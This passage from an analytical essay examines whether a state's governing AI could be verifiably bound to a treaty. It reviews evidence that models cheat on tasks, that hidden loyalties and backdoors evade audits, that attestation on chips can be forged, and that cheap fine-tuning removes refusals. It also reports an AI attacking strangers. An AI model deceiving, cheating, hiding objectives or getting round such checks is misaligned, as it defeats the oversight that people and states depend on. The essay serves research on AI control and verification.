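|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Explicit rules reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking challenges. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no instructions about cheating and 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions than without them.

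The lowest of these rates are far below the 22% that the declining power can tolerate at a share of 0.6. Running enough tests would not be difficult either. If every test were a fair sample of the real event, 13 successes in a row would rule out a failure rate above 22% with 95% confidence, and 106 would rule out a recurring risk above 2.8% per period.

An AI's behavior on ordinary tasks is poor evidence of how it would respond to an order to destroy a rival. In most of these tests, the AI broke a rule to finish a task, without anyone telling it to. A governing AI would face explicit orders from its own leaders to break the promise, and it might obey them even if it never takes shortcuts.

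Averages also hide rare but serious failures. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found the four break-ins described above and nothing else as serious. That is a tiny fraction, but few of those transcripts can have involved a comparable opportunity.

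Later leaders could also look for the circumstances in which the AI fails. If each wording of the order had an independent 0.8% chance of working, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of 100 wordings would work. The leaders could test the wordings on a private copy of the AI, then use the successful one only once.

A declining power shouldn't trust an AI just because it doesn't cheat on ordinary tasks. Leskelä points out that an agent with long-term plans has reason to be honest while little is at stake, however it intends to act later. The more it could gain by betrayal, the less it needs a good reputation afterwards, especially if it could eliminate the other side. Bad behavior in small matters is more informative, so a declining power could reasonably reject an AI that does cheat on ordinary tasks. Cawley (2026) is headlined *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger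 problems*, and InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Some of these differences could make q lower than the test results suggest. A military attack takes many steps, and a single refusal might stop it. If an attack needed ten copies of the AI to cooperate, and each did so independently 4.1% of the time, the attack would almost never happen. But the copies would have the same weights, so an argument that persuaded one would probably persuade the others.

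### Auditing for hidden objectives

Tests may miss a secret loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. An auditor might find it by searching for the underlying objective with long conversations, unusual prompts or *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal calculations to work out what it is representing or doing.

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that one interpretability method used in this work, the sparse autoencoder, can recover hidden objectives. It breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can often interpret. Asking the model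 about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

A larger experiment was less encouraging about interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings of texts for the model to continue outside the usual chat format.

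Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less. They raised the success rate on some models, but not on those that had learned their behavior from example conversations rather than written descriptions. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often used a tool too little or could not reach a correct guess from the evidence the tool produced. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

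Narrower loyalties are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70% of the intended situations and in at most 2.5% of similar situations where they were not meant to. Five simple auditing methods never uncovered the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician it favored. Knowing only what kind of conversation triggered it was not enough.

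A declining power would at least know whose secret orders to worry about. In the experiment, auditors who knew the politician's name got a revealing response in up to 17% of attempts, depending on the method and the model. That rate would be enough if they could try hundreds of times and recognize a true positive. But when the researchers had mixed the training examples with a much larger amount of harmless material, the rate never exceeded 3%. A rising power could also rehearse against any auditing method its rival was known to use, so the rival would benefit from keeping some of its methods secret. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for a similar reason.

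### Inspecting the training data

The rival could also ask to see the AI's training data. Lamerton and Roger had another AI read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. The harmful examples tended to get the highest ratings, even when they made up only about 3% of the data. However, the ratings became less precise as that share fell.

At that share, a sample of 100 contains about three harmful examples. Planted examples could be far rarer. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 documents are enough to plant a simple hidden behavior in models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A sample would almost certainly miss 250 documents in an enormous collection, so the inspectors would need an AI to read all of it, as well as proof that nothing was missing.

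Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a mathematical reason for some hope that inspectors can find a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a certain trigger. If someone plants the rule only through training examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. An inspector with equally many marked examples can therefore repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments with four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and remained hidden from such an inspector.

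But the inspector needs examples of the trigger, which in practice come from earlier attacks or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. The declining power might first see the trigger during the betrayal. The result also doesn't apply if someone edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, and a state that trains its own AI could do both.

### Planted behavior that nobody can find

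Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical inspection. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model looks normal to the bank, but the company secretly keeps a key that shows how to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

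Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions. The first works for any such model, and an inspector who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from an honest version. An inspector who had the weights might notice what was added. The second is undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and all the training data, though they proved this only for certain simple kinds of model. The company runs the standard training method on the honest data and tampers only with the method's random starting numbers, so that no efficient test can distinguish them from truly random ones. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

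In a governing AI, the key might be a slight change to the wording of an order that makes the AI ignore the treaty. The leaders who signed the treaty could keep the key and pass it on to their successors. The theorem about simple models does not prove that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a large language model from a rival that had its weights. But an honest rising power could not prove that its model had no backdoor, because a model with a perfectly hidden one would look the same. Further training might not remove a backdoor, and adding random noise to the AI's inputs works against one only if the defenders can estimate how much the key changes the input.

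### Training the AI together

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of searching the finished model. If both sides could confirm that the training had followed an agreed procedure on agreed data, with random numbers that neither side had chosen, nobody could have planted this kind of backdoor. They could produce the random numbers as follows:

1. Each side picks a random number and gives the other a sealed version of it, which it can no longer change.
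2. Both sides open their numbers.
3. They combine the two numbers and use the result in the training.

As long as one side picks honestly, the other cannot influence the result. The two sides would then have to watch the training or require cryptographic proof that each step was correct. Such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this suits a trainer that supplies only computing power. Checking is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as the rising power would. Its engineers might propose a design that their rivals could not evaluate, and explaining it fully would give away much of their lead. The rising power would also have to worry that its rival might try to slip in data that taught the AI to lower its defenses on a secret signal.

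Leskelä considers a more limited option, in which a state trains an agent for a single negotiation while the other side watches. This might reveal less of the state's technology. But a more capable system would still have to carry out the resulting agreement, and the observer would not have seen that system's training.

Joint training also does not solve the problem of unintended behavior. Nothing suggests that anyone planted Mythos 5's willingness to attack strangers, and its makers did not want it. Two states could build an AI together in good faith and still end up with one that explained the treaty correctly but broke it under pressure.

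### Whose AI does the inspecting

Much of this evidence comes from people and fairly small AI models inspecting systems they barely understand. Very capable AIs might do much better, because they could read all of the training data, run millions of varied tests and follow up every odd result. They might also discover general principles of intelligence that human researchers have missed, which would help with the redesign for transparency that Leskelä envisages.

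The declining power would not have to be certain that the AI is safe. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the AI hides a fatal loyalty, and an audit would detect such a loyalty 58% of the time if it existed, without ever raising a false alarm. A clean result would lower the chance to 30%, just low enough to keep the peace if the rising power promised a share of 0.65. With a 72% detection rate, a clean result would lower the chance to 22%, low enough to keep the peace with a promised share of 0.6. Ordinary espionage could lower it further, because somebody has to plant a backdoor, keep the key and pass it on, and any of those people might talk. A state that would lose heavily in a war could accept much more doubt.

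The 58% figure comes from a laboratory, however, and a government with a strong motive to deceive could make its AI harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues used two kinds of training to keep models from confessing. After the more effective kind, the advantage of the best tools largely disappeared on models that had learned their behavior from example conversations. The best tool still succeeded in 82.6% of runs on models that had learned from written descriptions and received the same training, but a deceptive government would choose example conversations because they make the AI harder to audit. Running the same audit twice would not help much if it missed the same things both times.

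The rising power is also likely to have the better AI, and Leskelä expects gaps in competence to make it easier to hide intentions. The declining power has some advantages as an inspector, since it can freeze the copy, restart it and question it as often as it likes, and the copy cannot remember earlier sessions. But the rising power's AI may have helped design the system under inspection, and it might have found hiding places that the weaker AI would never search.

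The declining power could not solve this by borrowing the rising power's AI for the inspection, since it would have to trust that AI first. A third country with a comparable AI could help if both sides trusted it. Leskelä describes how trust might spread through such intermediaries, with one system vouching for another because the two have similar designs or a long shared history.

Leskelä also imagines several AIs building a much more powerful arbitrator solely to judge whether others meant to keep their commitments. It might need to be vastly more capable than the systems it judged, since even people cannot read the mind of a worm, and running it could cost more than the agreements were worth. The builders could be fairly confident that none of them had secretly biased it only if their abilities were similar. A declining power that waited until its rival was far ahead could not have that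 confidence. It would do better to demand joint training or inspection early, while its own AI could still understand what the other side was doing.

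## Checking that no other AI is in charge

A declining power that trusts the copy it has inspected still needs to know whether that AI is running the other state, and whether the state has a second capable AI it could use instead. Doubt about either raises q. Suppose the declining power sees a 10% chance that the inspected AI would break the promise, a 5% chance that something else is running the state, and a 10% chance that the state has hidden an unbound AI. If these risks are independent, the binding fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 23%, slightly more than the 22% the declining power can tolerate at a share of 0.6.

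No states check each other's AI in this way today, but two long studies describe what it would take to verify international agreements on AI in general. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) starts from the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear technology to weapons. Each state would declare its large data centers and what it runs on them, and the other side would check that the declarations are true and complete. A state that wants to cheat will look for the check most likely to miss it, so the scheme is only about as reliable as its weakest part.

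In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet make such checks on what data centers compute, but could verify compliance with rules about it after five years of serious effort. They rated verification for AI-enabled weapons "very limited" at the time and "limited" after the same five years. A governing AI would run in data centers and command weapons, so binding it would require both kinds of check.

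### Matching the running AI to the inspected one

#### A fingerprint of the weights

The rising power could begin by publishing a *hash* of its governing AI's weights. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same string. The declining power would compute the hash of its own copy and compare it with the published one. The hash does not reveal the weights, so the rising power could show it to anyone.

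A matching hash proves only that both sides mean the same file. The state could keep that file in storage and run another. It could also run the right weights but change the AI's standing instructions or the software around it, for example by adding a program that rewrites the AI's refusals before they reach the army. The hash therefore has to cover the instructions and software too. Every ordinary update changes the hash, so the rival would have to inspect the AI again each time.

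#### Attestation by the chip

To show which file is running, the state needs evidence from the hardware. In *attestation*, the chip itself vouches for the software it has loaded:

1. A feature called secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software.
2. That software computes the hash of the AI's weights and code as it loads them.
3. The declining power sends the chip a random number, so that the state cannot replay an old answer.
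4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a private key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read.
5. The declining power checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the copy it inspected.

Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei and Google among the companies that have built or announced versions of *confidential computing*, a set of chip features, including secure boot, that lets several parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

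Companies usually offer these features to protect a customer's data from whoever operates the computer. In this case the operator would be the rising power, the party being checked, and it would have the chips in its own buildings and years to work on them. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys used for attestation. They could then make an AI appear to be running under Nvidia's protections when it was not. Battering RAM, another attack published that autumn, defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device costing about $50.

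Even before these attacks, Baker and colleagues doubted that current AI chips were secure enough. They cite Intel, which counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in chips they have already made. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data center chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

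A rising power that made its own chips could cheat more easily, because it could keep copies of the keys. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, to check the design, but this destroys the chips and would not reveal a copied key.

#### Recomputing some of the AI's work

The declining power could rely less on the rising power's chips by repeating some of their work. The rising power would record everything its AI received and produced. The declining power would pick entries from that record at random and run the inspected weights on the same inputs, using computers it trusted. A mismatch would suggest that something else had produced the original output.

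If another AI had produced 1% of the entries, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Such checks would soon expose a state that routinely governed through a different AI, but a betrayal may take only a few orders. If 100 entries out of 10 million were false, 300 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. The declining power could check every military order and sample the rest, but it would have to trust the state to label its orders honestly.

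The comparison is also inexact. Different chips may round numbers slightly differently, which can change a long answer. The rival therefore has to tolerate small differences, and the state could try to hide a change among them. Baker and colleagues warn that when inspectors use this method to check training, a state might be able to fake results it never computed.

The check would miss any orders that the state left out of the record. To detect omissions, both sides could agree to use devices that record a random sample of the traffic between chips, and power meters that show whether the chips are doing more work than the state declared. Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design and install such external devices in as little as several months, whereas new security features inside chips would take years to spread. However, the most thorough traffic recorders would require changing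 the networking hardware beside the chips, and power readings give only a rough idea of what a chip is doing.

None of this shows that the army obeys the AI, either. The state could build weapons that accept only commands signed by an attested copy of the AI, but its rival would then have to inspect the weapons, and Harack and colleagues are least hopeful about that kind of inspection.

### Cheaper software proofs and weaker cryptography

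A bug in the software that computes or signs the hash could let a state fake an attestation without touching the hardware. Engineers can rule out some bugs with *formal verification*, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. In 2025, Baker and colleagues called this labor-intensive and hard to apply to complex software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

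By October 2026, formal verification had become much cheaper because AI models could write the proofs for ordinary software. A suspicious rival doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a proof, because it can run the proof checker on its own computers. The programs that load, hash and sign an AI are much simpler than the AI itself, so two states could probably afford to prove the most important properties of all these programs. But the proofs assume that the chip works as described, and they cannot stop someone from reading a key off the memory connection. They also wouldn't show whether the AI is trustworthy, because nobody knows how to write "keeps the promise" as a formal specification for a neural network.

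Signatures may have become easier to forge, even though the software around them has become easier to secure. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

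If the weaknesses extend to the signatures that today's chips use, anyone who knows how to exploit them could forge an attestation without opening a chip. A similar break in a hash function might let a state prepare a bound AI and an unbound one with the same hash.

Switching to post-quantum signatures should protect against the weaknesses found so far. Three days before the companies' statement, the NSA (2026), the US government's codebreaking agency, urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" this change. But some chips contain keys or startup code that nobody can change after manufacture. Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends on being able to switch algorithms instead of trusting any single one. A binding meant to last for decades would need the same flexibility, even though letting engineers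 replace the signature system gives the state another opportunity to tamper with it.

The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public, and they restricted access to the details. A rising power with the best AI might likewise discover how to forge its own attestations years before the declining power knew this was possible. The declining power would therefore be wise to keep some checks that do not depend on cryptography.

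### Looking for a second AI

Proving that something exists is usually easier than proving that it does not. A state can show that it has a capability by using it, as Harack and colleagues observe, but no single demonstration can show that it has no secret team or facility. Their partial answer relies on computing power being finite. The more of a state's chips its rival can account for, the fewer are left to run a secret AI.

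#### Counting chips

Inspectors could track AI chips from the factory to their destruction, and visit a random sample to check that the chips are where the state says they are. Chips sold before the scheme began would be harder to trace, and the count would miss any chips made in a secret factory.

The count would also have to be very accurate. Suppose a state owns 10 million AI chips and its rival can account for 99% of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough to fill a very large data center. To rule out a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, the rival would have to account for 99.95%.

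Even that might not be enough, because the rising power could keep a copy of the unbound governing AI it had before the rewrite. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of chips for several months, such as training an advanced model, but a state that kept a copy would not have to train anything. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so no inspection could prove that the state had erased every copy.

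The state would still need chips to run the copy, but far fewer than to train it. A copy on a few hundred chips might reason as well as the original while doing much less at once. It probably could not run a whole government, but it might plan an attack or help engineers undo the binding. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced AI may be dangerous even on a small scale, and they think power meters, interviews and whistleblowers would probably not detect such use. Security features in chips or taps on their connections might prevent it if the weights were encrypted so that only monitored chips could use them. To keep anyone from making an unprotected copy, the state would have to start doing this before it trained the AI, and perhaps long before it offered the promise.

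#### Sites, spies and informers

Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could each provide some evidence without relying on the others:

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What the chips actually computed | The state may have broken them |
| Taps on connections between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
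| Power meters and other sensors | Whether chips do more work than declared | Small uses disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Secret sites, projects or orders | Only a few loyal people may know |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Whatever the state fails to conceal | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

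They expect states to be able to get around the first three until engineers have done much more development and testing. The other three could start sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

Satellites can help find large data centers, including by their heat. But a state could hide one underground, underwater or inside a building that seems to have another purpose, or it could spread the work over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that training across scattered sites will become almost as efficient as training in one place. However, hiding a data center involves more people who might talk, such as employees of the few companies that know how to build one underwater.

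The chance that someone reveals a violation can depend heavily on how many people know about it. Baker and colleagues count 287 people whom OpenAI credited with contributing to its model GPT-4. If each member of a team that size had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. With ten people, it would be about 10%. Running an old copy of an AI might take no more than ten people, and a state that governs through AI may employ fewer engineers anyway.

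Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The bound governing AI would be especially well placed to report violations, since it would have access to the state's budgets, electricity use and personnel records. Later leaders who wanted to put a second AI in charge would have to hide it from the governing AI while still relying on the governing AI to run the country.

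Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification in general. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under these conditions in the past. Neither condition would hold for a governing AI, which would have connections throughout the state's administration. An old copy running on a few hundred ordinary AI chips would also be hard to distinguish from civilian AI.

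### Keeping military secrets during inspection

The evidence that would reassure the declining power could also help it attack. An inspector who confirms the location of every military chip also learns what to bomb or sabotage. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has damaged earlier agreements. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers could use what they learned about his security forces to attack him. A state may therefore refuse an inspection it would have passed. But the tradeoff is not always prohibitive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

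The governing AI might be a rising power's most valuable secret. A rival with a complete copy could search it for weaknesses or use it to catch up. The rising power might welcome inspection only if it could keep the weights secret.

#### A shared data center

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides would build and guard together. The rising power would bring the encrypted weights, and the declining power would bring its secret tests. The computers would confirm that the weights matched the hash from the working system, run the tests and release only the results, so neither side would see the other's data.

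This protects the AI but limits the inspection, because a rival that receives only "pass" or "fail" cannot follow up on an odd answer as it could with its own copy of the AI. Baker and colleagues suggest letting an AI auditor design new tests inside the data center, since the two sides could erase the auditor's memory afterward. They would first have to agree on an auditor that both trusted.

#### Proofs that reveal nothing else

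A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The rising power could use one to prove that an order came from the weights that match the published hash, while keeping secret both the weights and the intelligence reports that led to the order. The declining power could check the proof without trusting the chip that produced it.

Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the order, so a state might reserve these proofs for its most dangerous decisions. Their security also depends on cryptographic assumptions that a better AI might overturn. A proof about one AI doesn't show whether another exists.

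#### Guarantees built into hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees could check the chips on site. A sealed device beside each chip, or around a whole server, would compare its activity with agreed rules. The device could report only whether the chip was complying, or lock the chip if it was not. If every advanced chip had such a device, the rival would have less need to find hidden data centers, because their chips would not run forbidden work. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centers in containers, which inspectors could examine before the army moved them to secret locations and monitor afterward.

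In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing states' secrets. The rising power would still worry that its rival had hidden something in the verification devices that could spy on its government or shut it down. Both sides could examine the designs and take some devices apart, and the rules could require several parties to approve any shutdown. But much of this technology has not been built. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in research grants for hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, which is very little for technology that two nuclear powers might depend on for their survival.

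### Arrangements made before the rewrite

Even if the inspected AI runs the state and no other capable AI exists, the promise may be a trap. The state may have used the loophole Leskelä points out and changed something in its surroundings beforehand, which would take a lot of work to check for.

Before the rewrite, for example, the rising power could plant malicious code in the declining power's electricity grid and set a timer to run it years later, without needing a second AI. It could also sign a defense pact with a small ally that had secret orders to provoke a war, or install sensors that would one day report an attack that never happened. The bound AI might then fight the declining power while believing it was acting in defense. Its honesty would make the deception more convincing, because foreign inspectors could confirm that it believed what it said.

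The declining power could demand that the rewrite follow soon after the agreement, to leave less time for such preparations. That would not help much if the rising power had planned the offer for years. The declining power could also ask for records of what the old AI had done, though the old AI might have falsified them.

The bound AI may be the best investigator available. It would have access to the state's archives and computer systems, and the binding could require it to search for hidden plans and disclose what it found. It could still miss a plan that a few people agreed on in person and never wrote down. It might also miss one the old AI designed, since the old AI could have tested its hiding places on a trial version of the bound AI.

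## Making the change impossible to undo

Inspectors can establish what the governing AI is like on the day they examine it, but the promise has to hold for years afterward, while the AI runs in buildings the rising power owns, under engineers who answer to its leaders. Once power has shifted, those leaders could try to escape the promise in four ways: retraining the AI, restoring an older copy, switching it off and acting through people, or building a successor without the constraint. If the promised share is 0.6, the declining power can tolerate a combined risk of about 2.8% per period from these four.

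Attestation might reveal an escape as it happened, but by then the declining power would be too weak to do much about it, so it needs barriers that prevent the escape.

### Retraining the AI

Late in training, developers teach most models to refuse certain requests, but a little further training, called fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a commercial model's safety training. Patell and Guest note that because fine-tuning is so cheap, a state might have to show both that its original AI was sound and that nobody has altered it since the inspection.

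Researchers have since tried to make models resist such tampering. Most of them work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A government that holds its own AI's weights has at least as much access as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands of training examples. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even the best defenses withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Each step adjusts the weights once, and even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

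*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. In a separate trial, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after training on just 64 harmful examples. The most effective defense lowered the score under the worst attack by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% of the general test right, compared with 45% for the undefended one. Refusing to break a treaty is the same kind of behavior as refusing a harmful request, so it would probably be about as easy to remove.

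#### Leaving knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got much better results by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents on topics related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as earlier defenses.

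The attack still took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expected an attacker to have more trouble finding good training data, since the biology dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to prepare. Leaders who wanted an obedient AI would not have this problem, because examples of obeying orders are easy to write.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) then questioned the result itself in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. These models contain two sets of weights that they always multiply together. In the filtered model, the researchers multiplied one set by 8 and divided the other by 8, which left its answers unchanged but altered how quickly it learned. They also rescaled the unfiltered model, which slowed its learning. They then gave all the models the same short fine-tuning on biology questions.

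| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. Filtering may still delay an attacker a little, because the rescaled model did somewhat worse on new questions and the researchers ran each attack only three times.

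Even perfect filtering of training data would not keep a promise from being undone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as laboratory methods, but not for *propensities*, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Keeping a promise is a propensity, and no set of documents could be removed to make an AI unable to obey its leaders.

Engineers could also rearrange the weights so that any further training becomes extremely slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues designed such a method in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), but they also proved that an attacker who understands it can restore the normal speed by adding to the model. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. The same limit applies to a broad class of similar methods. Their analysis leaves out attackers who can afford to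 train a model from scratch, which a rising power could certainly do.

Training therefore cannot protect the promise from people who have the weights and know how to use them. The two states would have to keep the engineers away from the weights, or make sure a retrained AI could not command anything important.

### Copies and custody

The two states could destroy the AI's earlier versions together, but the rising power might keep a hidden copy on a pocket-sized drive. Destroying them would achieve little anyway if engineers could copy the bound AI and retrain the copy in secret. Yet the rising power needs backups in case of fire or sabotage. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how advanced AI could make institutions extremely durable, points out that information stored in many places can survive anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort to destroy it. But every backup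 gives someone another chance to take the weights.

The rising power could instead build the weights into read-only chips. This would prevent anyone from quietly editing them there, but engineers could read the weights out and load them onto ordinary chips. The read-only chips would therefore have to calculate with the weights without revealing them, and the 2025 attacks on confidential computing show how hard it is to hide data on a chip from the chip's owner. Every legitimate improvement would also require new chips and another inspection.

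*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a more flexible version called *hardware locking*, which ties a model to particular secure hardware. According to the paper, this would probably help only in niche applications, partly because many developers could not afford the specialized equipment. Two governments trying to protect a single AI could more easily afford it.

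#### Dividing control between the two states

Under split custody, neither state could change the AI alone. For example, the two states could run some of the AI's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, on the declining power's computers. The rising power would then need its rival's cooperation to run or retrain the whole AI.

But the AI would have to send data across the border for every token, or word fragment, it produced. If each round trip took a tenth of a second, a 1,000-token order would take 100 seconds longer. The declining power could also paralyze the rising power's government by disconnecting its own computers. And if the declining power held only a small part of the AI, the rising power might reconstruct that part, as attackers can already do easily with small models.

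Encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it could in principle hide the weights from whoever runs them. But current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is more than ten thousand times larger.

The states could more easily share the authority to change the AI. Data centers and weapons would accept only software that both states had signed. The rising power could then run its government on its own, but it would need its rival's consent to install a modified AI. This arrangement still depends on locks inside equipment that the rising power owns, and a dominant state would have plenty of time to break them or build equipment without them.

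A lock that only delays an escape can still prevent a war. Suppose the declining power gets 0.6 per period until the lock fails and 0.1 after that. It does better by waiting than by attacking if the lock is certain to hold for at least 16 periods. If the promised share is 0.7 instead of 0.6, 11 periods are enough.

### Switching the AI off

A government that could not change its AI might stop using it and give its orders to people instead. In the running example, whether its leaders would gain from this depends on how strong the state would be without the AI. Let p be the chance that its human-run forces would win a war. The declining power could expect 9 − 10p from fighting, so the leaders could offer it that much and keep 1 + 10p. If p is above 0.3, this is more than the 4 they would get by keeping a promise of 0.6. The rising power had a 0.4 chance of winning before the shift, so for its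 leaders not to gain by abandoning the AI, the state would have to be weaker without it than it was then.

The binding therefore holds only if the AI controls the weapons, communications and factories that would decide a war, they cannot work without it, and no official can take back control. Human officers might gradually lose the skill to fight without the AI, but a government that expected to want its freedom back could keep a trained reserve and call it a precaution against breakdowns. So the treaty would have to limit human-run forces as well as AI systems.

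Somebody would also have to notice if officials began to rebuild such forces. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could suppress challengers with little effort, because it could produce loyal AI systems that far outnumbered the people it ruled. These systems could watch people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or an organization of similar strength. A governing AI could protect a treaty in the same way, but it would be watching its own country's citizens and elected leaders, and few governments would accept that to reassure a rival.

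A milder arrangement would let officials switch the AI off, but doing so would lock its weapons until an AI signed by both states was running again. Officials could then stop a malfunctioning AI, but they could not take over its weapons to launch an attack. However, the country would be nearly defenseless while the weapons were locked, and an enemy might try to cause a shutdown just before attacking.

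### Building a successor

AI systems already help build their successors, so a bound AI might help build an unbound one. To prevent this, Patell and Guest suggest a rule that system n helps build system n+1 only if n+1 will carry the same guarantee. The guarantee includes this rule, so n+1 would apply it to n+2, and so on.

The rule restrains only the bound AI, so leaders could still turn to human engineers or a foreign AI. The rule works best if the bound AI is so far ahead that nobody can build a competitive successor without it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as help. For example, if the AI discovers a better training method for medical models, it has also helped anyone who later uses that method to build an unbound successor.

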